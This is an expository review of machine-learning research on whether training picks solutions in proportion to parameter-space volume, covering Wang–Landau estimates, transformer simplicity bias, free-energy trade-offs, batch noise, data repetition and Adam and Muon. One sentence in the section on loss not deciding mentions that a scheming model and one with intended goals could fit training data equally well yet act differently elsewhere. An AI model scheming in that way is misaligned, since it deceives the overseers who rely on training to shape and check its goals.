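Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Peleg and Hein. They borrowed methods from molecular simulation, where entropy is the logarithm of the number of states with a given property. In a neural network, it is the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with that property. For four tasks, they estimated the entropy of every combination of training loss and test performance, then looked at which test performance had the highest entropy when training loss was low. Guess and check would usually end up there.

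In most cases, test accuracy at the peak was at least as high as with carefully tuned SGD. On MNIST, with 250 training images and a network of 362 weights, the typical solution by volume had a test accuracy of 0.76, against 0.68 for SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) had earlier reported high test accuracy at the peak in a small network trained on points arranged in spirals. That accuracy increased with depth, which fits the second matrix theorem better than it fits Peleg and Hein's image experiments.

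One of the four tasks was language modelling, but it provides little evidence about language models' own parameter spaces, because Yang and colleagues left a pretrained encoder fixed and sampled only the weights of a small network on top of it. In one task, the advantage over SGD had disappeared at a width of 1,000 units, and in the journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the advantage is more pronounced in narrower networks.

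Pakman and colleagues suspected that Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues because they had used much less data. To test this, they needed to measure volumes for training sets too large for guess and check. Because each weight in their networks has only two possible values, measuring a volume means counting weight settings. Let g(A,Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. With D training images, the probability that guess and check ends at a setting that classifies Q test images correctly is proportional to g(D,Q).

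Even their smallest network has far too many settings to count one by one. Pakman and colleagues estimated g with Wang–Landau sampling, which physicists introduced in 2001. It is a random walk through the weight settings that adjusts its own odds as it goes:

1. Set g(A,Q) = 1 for every pair of scores, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new scores, A′ and Q′.
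3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A,Q)/g(A′,Q′)). Otherwise, undo it.
4. Multiply g by f at the current pair of scores, and add one to a count of visits there.
5. Once all the visit counts are nearly equal, reset them to zero, replace f with √f, and go on from step 2. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

Suppose a million settings give one pair of scores and a hundred give another. An ordinary random walk would almost never visit the second pair. If the estimates of g are right, step 3 always accepts a move from the common pair to the rare one, and accepts a move back with probability 1 in 10,000. The walk then spends equal time at both. If it visits one pair too often, step 4 raises the estimate there, which makes further visits less likely. Equal visit counts therefore indicate that the estimates have the right proportions, and the shrinking factor f refines them.

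To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only the six highest training scores and a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracy around the peak. They split this range into overlapping parts, ran a walk for each part on a separate graphics processor, and let neighbouring walks swap settings. The runs with 300 or 600 training images still took 274 to 645 hours.

### Does gradient descent's advantage shrink with more data?

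Pakman and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For comparison, they also trained the networks by gradient descent, using Adam and a method that stores a real number for each weight but uses only its sign in the network. The table gives the networks' test accuracies for random sampling and for gradient descent that used the full training set at each step. The error ratio is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

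| Data and network | Random / gradient descent, 30 images | 300 images | 600 images | Gap in points at 30, 300, 600 | Error ratio at 30, 300, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 1.73, 1.99, 2.17 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 1.57, 1.39, 1.87 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 1.71, 1.97, 2.08 |
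| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 1.66, 1.61, 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 1.46, 1.42, 1.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 1.72, 1.69, 1.56 |

The gap is much smaller at 600 images than at 30 in every row. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's own bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows. If this trend continued, the typical solution by volume for a large dataset would be about as good as the trained one.

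But a shrinking gap is weak evidence for this. When two error rates both fall towards zero, the difference between them has to shrink, even if one stays at twice the other. The ratio of the error rates avoids this problem, and by that measure random sampling falls further behind on MNIST but catches up on Fashion-MNIST.

Any extrapolation to more data depends heavily on whether the methods are compared by the difference or the ratio between their error rates. If each base network's error rates kept following the power laws that connect its results at 30 and 600 training images, the MNIST network at 60,000 images would have an error rate of about 5.0% with random sampling and 1.6% with gradient descent. The gap would be only 3.4 percentage points, but random sampling would make about three times as many errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the two error rates would be about 10.5% and 10.0%. Two training-set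 sizes cannot establish a power law, so these figures only illustrate how little the data constrain the answer.

The rise in the MNIST ratio also depends on the version of gradient descent. When Pakman and colleagues ran a second version with small random batches, the base network's ratio fell from 1.62 to 1.37, while the wider network's still rose, from 1.65 to 1.80. The batch results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations as high as ten points, so neither trend is reliable.

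Mingard and colleagues' comparison at 10,000 MNIST images gives an error ratio slightly below 1, which supports the idea that the advantage disappears. But the comparison used a two-class task and a mathematical stand-in for random sampling, so its result can't simply be added to the MNIST rows.

Data size alone also can't reconcile the earlier results, because Yang and colleagues' training sets, which had between 40 and 2,500 examples, overlapped in size with those of Pakman and colleagues. With 250 MNIST images, Yang and colleagues found random sampling ahead by 8 points, but with 300, Pakman and colleagues found gradient descent ahead by 8 to 17 points.

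The number of weights is a plausible reason the results differ. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had about 1.4 weights per training image, and Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 250. Peleg and Hein's experiments, the first matrix theorem and the 1,000-unit network all suggest that gradient descent improves relative to random sampling as networks get wider. But in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, doubling a layer's width had no consistent effect on the gap between the two methods, and it usually made random sampling slightly more accurate. The restriction to two possible weight values and the quality of each group's SGD training could also have contributed.

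Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak in g(D,Q) gets sharper as the training set grows, which they take as a sign that volume concentrates on a narrower set of functions. A sharper peak makes the outcome of guess and check more predictable, but it could also make gradient descent's solutions more unusual. Near a peak, the logarithm of the density falls roughly with the square of the distance times the curvature. For the base network on MNIST, the gap between the peak and gradient descent's solutions fell from 30.2 to 13.5 points, which reduces its square by a factor of five. If the curvature rose by more than that, gradient descent's solutions became a smaller fraction of the volume even as the gap closed. The measurements don't show whether this happened, because most of the gaps are wider than the ten-point range that the random walks covered.

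### How data change the sizes of low-loss regions

Fan and colleagues found that fitting extra examples shrinks a low-loss region even when their labels are correct, which the poisoning experiments had left open. They trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST images, then measured the region around each network using the loss on the same 60 images. The network trained on only those 60 images had the largest region and a test accuracy of about 67%, while the one trained on the full dataset had a much smaller region and an accuracy of about 98%.

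Solutions that generalize very well therefore exist even with little data, but they take up little of the weight space and training does not find them. Peleg and Hein saw something similar in their narrowest LeNet. Some of its weight settings fit the small training set and generalized well, but SGD found them only when it trained on 400 images.

Adding data shrinks the regions by different amounts. The network trained on 60 images gets many of the added images wrong, so its average loss rises above the threshold and its region vanishes. The network trained on 60,000 already fits the added images, so its region shrinks much less and becomes large compared with the alternatives. This difference in shrinkage is the geometric version of the posterior's (1 − ε)^m penalty for errors.

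For image tasks, Fan and colleagues fitted a power law to the size of the regions that training found. The longest distance they could move from the trained weights within the region, in any sampled direction, was proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. For a fully connected network on MNIST, α was about −0.18, so a thousandfold increase in data shortens the distance to about 28% of its original length. The exponent was −0.34 for a similar network on CIFAR-10 and −0.09 for a convolutional network on MNIST. Networks that did better with little data tended to have exponents closer to zero.

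In each of these image tasks, the network trained on a given amount of data had a larger region than networks trained on more, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Two other tasks, the spiral problem and arithmetic modulo 97, did not follow this pattern once the training sets were large enough. Training sometimes found smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that the small regions may be numerous enough to have the larger total volume, which would make the results consistent with the hypothesis, but they have not counted the regions.

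The arithmetic task also shows that the result can depend on how long training lasts. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 epochs to 5,000, the training loss barely changed, but the volume shrank steadily and test accuracy eventually rose sharply, a delayed improvement called grokking. Measuring volume only at the end of training therefore cannot establish why training ended in that region. Fan and colleagues leave open whether any of these patterns hold for language.

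### Do untrained transformers favour simple functions?

Current language models are transformers, in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the content. If basin volume explains what these models learn, setting their parameters at random should also tend to produce simple functions.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, tested this on functions that map a string of bits to yes or no. They measured complexity by sensitivity, the chance that flipping one randomly chosen bit changes the answer. A function picked uniformly at random has sensitivity of about 1/2. Parity, which gives yes when the number of ones is even and no otherwise, has sensitivity 1 because every flip changes the answer. A function that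 depends on only a few bits of a long string has low sensitivity.

They sampled between 75 and 1,000 random networks for each design, mostly with strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights from a wide distribution, most transformers had very low sensitivity, far lower than that of LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both designs had low sensitivity, though transformers still averaged lower. The strength of the bias therefore depends on the prior, as it did for the tanh networks of Mingard, Rees and colleagues.

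Mingard and colleagues had found in other architectures that SGD roughly follows the posterior, and Bhattamishra and colleagues reasoned from this that training should also favour low sensitivity in transformers. They also trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, and the transformers learned much less sensitive functions. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the difference must come from the architecture or from how training interacts with it. Transformers were also less sensitive than LSTMs at initialization, but matching that ordering is a much looser test than comparing the frequencies of individual functions.

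This bias clearly helps in some tasks. When the correct answer depended on only a few of the bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong, transformers generalized almost perfectly, while LSTMs memorized the errors. The bias can also do harm. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites later work that used transformers' extreme simplicity bias to construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn.

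Not every architecture has the same bias. Pakman and colleagues summarize Teney and colleagues (2024) as showing that most of a network's parameter space corresponds to functions of one characteristic level of complexity, which is often low. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that this level depends particularly on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies.

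"Simple" also has a narrower meaning for transformers than it did for the seven-input network. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) defines the sensitivity of a string as the number of bits whose flip would change the answer for that string. It proves that a random transformer almost surely has many strings for which no single flip changes the answer. If a transformer has L layers and represents each position by D numbers, functions with fewer than N^((D−1)/(2L)−5) zero-sensitivity strings of length N take up no volume once N is large enough.

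Parity, which transformers are known to have trouble learning, falls into this class. So does the function that returns the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. Few functions have a shorter description than this one, yet its volume is zero on long strings. The majority function, which checks whether there are more ones than zeros, takes longer to describe, but on most strings no single flip changes the answer. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it reliably and conjecture that its volume is positive. A function's volume in a transformer therefore depends on how much its output changes when its input changes slightly, and a short description does not guarantee a large volume.

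Kövér and colleagues call the zero-volume functions unlearnable, and they found that the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training. But the theorem sets a very strict standard, requiring a transformer to be right on strings of every length with a fixed margin of confidence. Practical transformers include a small constant that prevents division by zero, and with that constant they can meet the standard only for functions that give every string the same answer. Zero volume is also less of an obstacle to gradient descent than to guess and check. In the two-parameter example, the single perfect point at the centre of the disc has zero volume, but gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to it. A transformer close enough to a perfect solution could be right on every string up to some great length, which is enough for a language model with a limited context.

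These studies establish a bias in the prior. Testing the volume hypothesis also requires comparing trained transformers with transformers sampled by volume. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) makes this comparison for small networks that learn modular arithmetic.

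## What changes when each token is seen only once?

Small classifiers can get every training example right, but no weight setting lets a language model predict every training token correctly. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the same beginning can have many continuations. Thousands of documents start with "The" and continue with different words. The model makes the same prediction after "The" each time, so it is wrong about most of them.

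A model can't memorize the rest of the text either. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 225.8 billion weights that trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. At 32 bits per weight, the model can store about a quarter of a bit per token, far too little to record which token came next in ordinary text.

Formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its data therefore include a floor. A common one is

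L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the average loss per token on new text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, call E the irreducible loss, because it would remain even with unlimited weights and data. The last term explains why pretraining usually stops before it reaches a minimum. The term shrinks as D grows but never reaches zero, so more fresh text would always lower the loss a little further. Developers stop when they run out of data or computation.

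Training on fresh text also removes the gap between fitting the data and generalizing, because the loss on each new batch estimates the loss on similar text. The volume hypothesis is therefore not needed to explain why a model that fits its training text also predicts new text well. It could still explain why training produces one model rather than another with a similar loss.

### Trading loss against volume

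Guess and check can be adapted to models that output probabilities. The procedure draws the weights at random, has the network generate n tokens by sampling from its own predictions, and accepts the weights only if every token matches the training data. A given set of weights is accepted with probability e^(−nL), where L is now the average training loss in nats per token. At a loss of 1 nat per token, the network typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/e, or 37%. The accepted weights follow the posterior, in which the probability of each weight setting is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL).

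Now take a low-loss region whose best weight setting has loss L. Settings that are worse than this by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because their chance of acceptance is so much lower. The rest of the region is the volume within about 1/n of the best loss. Since the volume within ε of the best loss shrinks like ε^λ, this part shrinks like n^(−λ). The posterior probability of the region is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

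F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training tokens, L is the lowest average loss in the region, λ is the region's learning coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm. A lower F means a more probable region, and region A is e^(F_B − F_A) times as likely as region B. The strong version of the volume hypothesis for language models is that the probability of training ending in a region is proportional to e^(−F). A weaker version applies this only to regions with the same loss, where nL cancels and relative probability depends only on volume.

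In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same two terms by asking how short a message could transmit the training data. The sender first describes a model and then uses it to encode the text. The encoded text takes about nL nats, and describing the weights precisely enough takes about λ log n.

Suppose region A has a λ that is 10⁸ lower than region B's, and n is 10¹³. Since ln n is about 29.9, A's larger volume gives it an advantage of about 3 × 10⁹ nats. If B's loss is lower by 0.0003 nats per token, B gains the same amount over 10¹³ tokens, and the two regions are about equally likely. If the difference is 0.001 nats per token, B is overwhelmingly more likely. The table shows how the break-even difference depends on the amount of data. The last row uses the size of the corpus in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has more than 32 trillion tokens.

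| Training tokens n | Value of a λ difference of 10⁸, in nats | Loss difference per token that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 0.025 |
| 10¹² | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 0.0028 |
| 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 0.0003 |
| 3.2 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10⁹ | 0.0001 |

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the volume term only in proportion to log n, so a posterior sampler can switch regions as data accumulate. If B's loss is lower by 0.001 nats per token, the sampler would favour A until about 2.9 trillion tokens and B after that. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that tracked such switches in a toy network with more features to represent than dimensions. The loss fell as λ rose, both under Bayesian updating and in SGD training, but the theory is mature only for the Bayesian case.

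The λ difference of 10⁸ is an illustration. λ can be at most half the number of weights, so a difference that large is possible in a model with 100 billion weights. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ to be only in the hundreds for models with up to 6.9 billion weights, which they list as a sign that current estimation methods give unrealistic values for large networks. A λ difference of 100 would correspond to about 3,000 nats, and a loss difference of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token would cancel it.

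### When the loss does not decide

Two models can predict the training data equally well and still behave differently elsewhere. They might differ only on prompts about events after the data were collected. Their loss difference is then exactly zero, and further training on the same kind of text doesn't change that. Under the formula, a λ difference of 1 makes one model n times as likely as the other, or 10¹³ times as likely in the example.

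A difference in volume can outweigh a small difference in loss. Suppose the two models' predictions differ on one training token in a million, and one model predicts those tokens better by one nat each. Over 10¹³ tokens this adds up to 10⁷ nats, far less than the other model's volume advantage of 3 × 10⁹ nats. At one nat per token, the better predictor would be favored only if the predictions differed on more than about one token in 3,300.

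Large datasets make basin volume less important for how well a model predicts text, but they don't determine how it behaves in situations the data contain no evidence about. For example, a schemer and a model with the intended goals could fit the training data equally well and behave differently in those situations.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula assumes that the data points are independent, but each token in a text depends on the tokens before it. Urdshals and colleagues call this assumption a "severe theoretical weakness" for language. They suggest treating a whole context window, the stretch of text the model processes at once, as a single data point. With windows of 4,096 tokens, 10¹³ tokens make about 2.4 billion data points. The example barely changes: the total loss stays the same, log n falls from 29.9 to 21.6, and the break-even loss difference falls from 0.0003 to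 about 0.0002 nats per token. Treating windows as data points is reasonable for pretraining, where training code feeds them in more or less independently. Urdshals and colleagues say that their framework does not yet explain what fine-tuning adds.

It is also hard to guarantee that n is large enough for the formula to be accurate. The formula omits a smaller term in log log n and a term that does not grow with n. The constant term can be very large in a large model. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, this term includes half the logarithm of the curvature, summed over all directions. In a model with 10¹¹ weights, an average difference of 0.1 in log curvature between two regions would change the sum by 5 × 10⁹ nats, more than the entire volume term in the example. Two regions with the same λ can therefore differ enormously in volume, as in the earlier two-parameter case where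 one direction was almost flat.

The biggest assumption is that training draws a sample from the posterior. A single pass doesn't by itself violate this assumption, because exact Bayesian updating also uses each data point once. But an optimizer takes a limited number of steps from one starting point, and it may never come near the region to which the formula assigns high probability.

### Does batch noise affect which solution training finds?

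If SGD samples something like the posterior, the obvious mechanism is the batch noise in Smith and Le's argument. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so changing the batch size tests whether the noise influences what a network learns.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, ran this test with fresh data ("online" training) and with repeated data ("offline" training).

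| Network | Online data | Offline data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images | 50,000 of those images, repeated |
| ConvNext-T, an image classifier | ImageNet photographs, 10 epochs with random alterations | About 128,000 of the photographs, repeated |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4, repeated |

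The experiments compared runs after equal numbers of steps, so large batches were not penalized for using more data and computation per step. With repeated data, networks trained on small batches often ended with a lower test loss. With fresh data this advantage disappeared, and large batches did better throughout. Small batches were still more efficient per example, which saves computation but doesn't show which solutions they lead to. The ImageNet runs are weaker evidence than the other two sets of runs because they made ten passes over altered images, which only imitates fresh data.

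Large batches could give a lower loss for either of two reasons. The noise from small batches might send training down a different path (a "fork in the road"), or it might only slow training down on the same path, which Vyas and colleagues call the "golden path". To test this, they started training GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 partway through. The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used large batches from the beginning, shifted in time. If noise had sent the first run down a different path, increasing the batch size should not have brought its loss onto that curve.

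They also compared the networks' predictions, measuring the distance between two networks as half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities, averaged over test data. After the switch, the distance between the formerly noisy run and a low-noise run at the same loss was nearly the same as the distance between two low-noise runs with different starting weights.

That baseline limits what the result implies for the volume hypothesis, because two runs with different starting weights may already make quite different predictions. Vyas and colleagues found that batch noise adds almost nothing to this variation, but they did not measure how often training finds each function or compare those frequencies with volumes. Their finding counts against the idea that batch noise makes training sample by volume, but it leaves open the explanation that Mingard and colleagues preferred,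 in which solutions with a large volume also have large basins of attraction and the starting weights mostly determine which solution training finds.

At least one kind of bias still mattered when training used fresh data. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, improved the test loss in single-pass training on CIFAR-5m. In its simplest form, weight decay has the same effect on the loss as a prior that favours small weights.

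### Wide basins and deep basins

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, seems to find the opposite. The researchers trained language models with 170 million weights for 20,480 steps, using batches of between 0.49 and 7.8 million tokens. They moved the final weights along a random direction and recorded how fast the loss rose. Small batches gave wider basins, in which the loss rose more slowly, while large batches gave deeper ones, with a lower loss at the bottom.

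Their explanation is a theorem about noisy training near several minima. In the long run, the probability of finding the model in basin i is

P(i) ∝ e^(−L_i/τ) / √(det H_i),

where L_i is the loss at the bottom and H_i is the matrix of second derivatives there, which describes how sharply the loss curves upward. The factor 1/√(det H_i) is proportional to the volume of the bowl-shaped region within a given distance of the lowest loss. The temperature τ measures the noise and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

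At equal loss, the theorem is exactly the volume hypothesis for individual basins. When losses differ, it weighs loss against volume as the free-energy formula does, but with 1/τ in place of n, so the weight on loss depends on the noise rather than the amount of data. For example, if one basin is deeper by 0.01 nats and the other is wider, with a log det H lower by 1,000, the two are equally likely at τ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the noise makes the deeper basin e⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as the wider one, and doubling it makes the wider basin e²⁵⁰ times as likely as the deeper one.

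The theorem requires the loss to curve upward in every direction at each minimum, so all the minima have the same λ and differ in volume only through the curvature term that the free-energy formula drops. It also assumes infinitely small steps, noise of a particular shape, and enough time for the model to move between basins until its probability of being in each one settles. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions, and it is not obvious how a real training run could meet the last one.

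Experiments by Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the wide and deep basins may not be separate. When they increased the batch size by a given factor at different points in training, all the loss curves ended up on the same trajectory. A model stuck in a wide, shallow basin should have stayed there, or at least taken longer to leave when the increase came later. Zhou and colleagues say their theory cannot fully explain this result, which Vyas and colleagues would predict.

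The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, even though the terms "basin selection" and "golden path" suggest different pictures. Noise can keep a model in a wider part of a region, and the model can move to a deeper part when the noise falls. Zhou and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 had nearly the same effect on the loss as making the batches 16 times larger, or as cutting the learning rate by a factor of four and making the batches four times larger. Most pretraining runs lower the learning rate towards the end, so they probably lose much of the width that came from earlier noise.

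Zhou and colleagues did not compare the models' predictions, so they cannot rule out that runs with the same loss had learned different functions. A slice along one random direction is also a poor guide to volume in a space with 170 million dimensions. The run with the largest batches processed about 160 billion tokens, against 10 billion for the run with the smallest. It drew on a sample of about 100 billion tokens, so it must have repeated some of them. Neither the extra data nor the repetition undermines the collapse of the curves, but the extra data could explain part of the difference in depth.

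### How much current pretraining repeats its data

Whether data is fresh or repeated matters because pretraining increasingly repeats data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect repetition to become common because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes several passes over the same data as already frequent.

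Published training recipes vary widely in how often they repeat data. The model in *OPEN-1B* (2026) was trained on 89% of each of its sources, with no document repeated except for near-duplicates that appear in more than one source. The two models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) made four passes over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text in the first stage of training.

Many developers repeat only their best data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes repeating web text up to seven times, depending on its quality. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating the highest-quality and synthetic text for several epochs and leaving out the medium-quality web text. Poolside used software to rephrase text from small high-quality datasets for its second model, which substantially reduced exact repetition compared with its first.

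Repeating training data a few times changes little. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training for about four epochs does almost no harm compared with using fresh data, and that further repetition stops helping at around 40 epochs. Chai and Xiong measured the effect in more detail, in models with 23 to 361 million weights. A token's second appearance was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five epochs when the model had up to 20 training tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs when it had 300.

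Their measure of the cost of repetition gives a rough idea of how far these recipes are from the small-network setting. The extra loss, compared with the same amount of fresh text, depends on

z = (R − 1) × N / U,

where R is the number of epochs, N is the number of weights and U is the number of unique tokens. For the larger Loopie model, with about 20 billion weights, z is about 0.1. The fitted law then predicts an extra loss of only 0.002 bits per byte of text, although this model is far larger than those behind the law and has a different design. It also has about 28 unique tokens for every weight, whereas the networks of Pakman and colleagues had far more weights than training images.

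Heavier repetition brings back overfitting. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed a repeated collection of 100 million tokens with general web text. When the collection was mathematical and scientific text, a model with 520 million weights had a loss on unseen text from the same source about 0.5 nats higher with 16 passes than with 8, despite twice as much training. Larger models also tolerate less repetition when the amount of unique data is fixed. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million weights to 4 at 2 billion.

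The average number of epochs over a whole corpus can therefore be misleading. A large model may train on most of its web text once and on a small, valuable subset many times. Its training loss on that subset can fall well below its loss on similar new text, so solutions that fit the training data equally well can again differ in how they generalize. The small-network experiments are most relevant in this situation, and it is also where Vyas and colleagues found that batch noise affects the outcome. Fine-tuning is often closer to this situation than pretraining is. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 trained for two epochs on more than two million examples during fine-tuning, and that Llama 3 also made multiple passes.

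## Do Adam and Muon favour solutions in proportion to volume?

The free-energy formula assumes that training samples from the posterior. Plain SGD would do so under Smith and Le's two conditions, that its noise is constant and equal in every direction. With small steps, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, it would then follow the Langevin equation, which describes a particle that slides downhill while heat jostles it. After a long time, the probability density at weights w is proportional to

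e^(−C(w)/T),

where C is the loss summed over the training examples, plus any penalty on large weights, and T is a temperature that grows with the noise. At T = 1 this is the posterior, so volume decides between two equally deep minima.

The noise grows with εN/B, where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. Smith and Le tested whether this quantity matters by training a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. The noise clearly affected test accuracy, but this is a much weaker finding than showing that training samples the posterior. Real batch noise also meets neither condition.

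### Two curvatures

The two-weight loss L = ½(x² + 100y²) is enough to show what goes wrong. Its curvature is 100 times as large along y as along x, and the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. After n data points, the posterior has standard deviations of 1/√(1 + n) along x and 1/√(1 + 100n) along y, so it is wider along x, but never by more than a factor of 10.

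On the quadratic loss x²/2 + 50y², gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise shrinks x as e^(−t) and y as e^(−100t). If the starting points have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, then at t = 0.1 the standard deviation is still 0.90 along x but only 0.000045 along y, a ratio of about 20,000. The ratio keeps growing throughout training. Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss in this way to argue that training does not sample the posterior on small scales.

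Noise stops the collapse, but the final shape depends on the noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* derives the shape from four assumptions: the noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss is quadratic with upward curvature in every direction. In the simplest case, where the noise in each direction is independent, the long-run variance along direction i is

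εcᵢ / (2Baᵢ),

where cᵢ is the variance of the gradient noise from a single example and aᵢ is the curvature. If the noise is equal in both directions, the standard deviation is 10 times as large along x as along y, the same ratio as in the posterior for large n. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the curvature cancels and the spread is the same in both directions. Scherlis and Belrose say that noise in practice is indeed stronger in steeper directions.

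The overall size of the spread must also match the posterior's. Mandt and colleagues show that a learning rate of 2B/(Nc) gives the closest match to the posterior, where c is the average noise variance per direction. Developers choose learning rates to make training fast and stable, so they have no reason to use this value.

None of this determines which minimum SGD reaches. Mandt and colleagues say their assumptions often fail during the earlier search phase, and that the time SGD needs to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier.

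### Applying volume only to the choice of region

In the quadratic example, every starting point leads to the same minimum, so the distorted spread has no effect on where training ends. This is why Scherlis and Belrose give up the claim about positions within a region and keep the claim about the choice between regions. For two low-loss regions A and B, they split the odds into two parts:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [V(A) / V(B)] + log [ρ(A) / ρ(B)].

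V is a region's volume, and ρ is the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability density in that region. The equation holds for any optimizer, so it yields a prediction only with the added claim that the volume term is still larger than the ρ term at the end of training.

Mingard and colleagues expect other influences to matter little when volumes differ by many orders of magnitude. But if A's volume is only ten times B's, a hundredfold preference for B makes B ten times as likely as A. Changing the optimizer changes only ρ, not V, so we need to know how much Adam and Muon change ρ.

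### What Adam and Muon do to a gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its recent gradients and v of their squares. It then updates the weight by

w ← w − ηm / (√v + δ),

where η is the learning rate and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step m/√v is either 1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount and only the sign of its gradient counts. At the point (1, 1) in the quadratic example the gradient is (1, 100). SGD moves 100 times as far along y as along x, whereas Adam's first step is equally long in both directions.

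Muon works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon averages recent gradients, as Adam does, and then uses a fast approximation to set all the nonzero strengths to 1. For example, the gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a pattern with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which has strength 4, and a pattern with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which has strength 2. Muon makes the two equally strong, which gives rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adam evens out the gradient weight by weight instead, so its first step changes all four entries equally, which follows the first pattern and loses the second completely.

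### The natural-gradient argument

Scherlis and Belrose expect adaptive methods to benefit less from volume than SGD. They compare these methods to natural gradient descent, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes the network's predictions rather than its weights. Natural gradient descent behaves roughly like SGD in a space of functions. On the volume account, simple functions have an advantage because the architecture lets so many weight settings produce them, and a method that moves through functions directly would remove this advantage. If Adam approximates natural gradient descent, it should remove part of it.

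They suggest this is why Adam often generalizes worse than SGD, and conclude that natural gradient descent itself would lower the loss very efficiently but generalize badly. They do not test the argument.

However, Mandt and colleagues prove that, under their four assumptions, multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the full noise covariance makes SGD sample the posterior exactly, given the right step size. The table applies their equations to the quadratic example, ignoring momentum.

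| Method | Noise variance | Spread along x divided by spread along y |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, large n | Not applicable | 10 |
| SGD | Equal in both directions | 10 |
| SGD | Proportional to curvature | 1 |
| SGD with steps divided by the square root of the noise variance, roughly as in Adam | Proportional to curvature | 3.2 |
| SGD with steps divided by the noise variance | Proportional to curvature | 10 |

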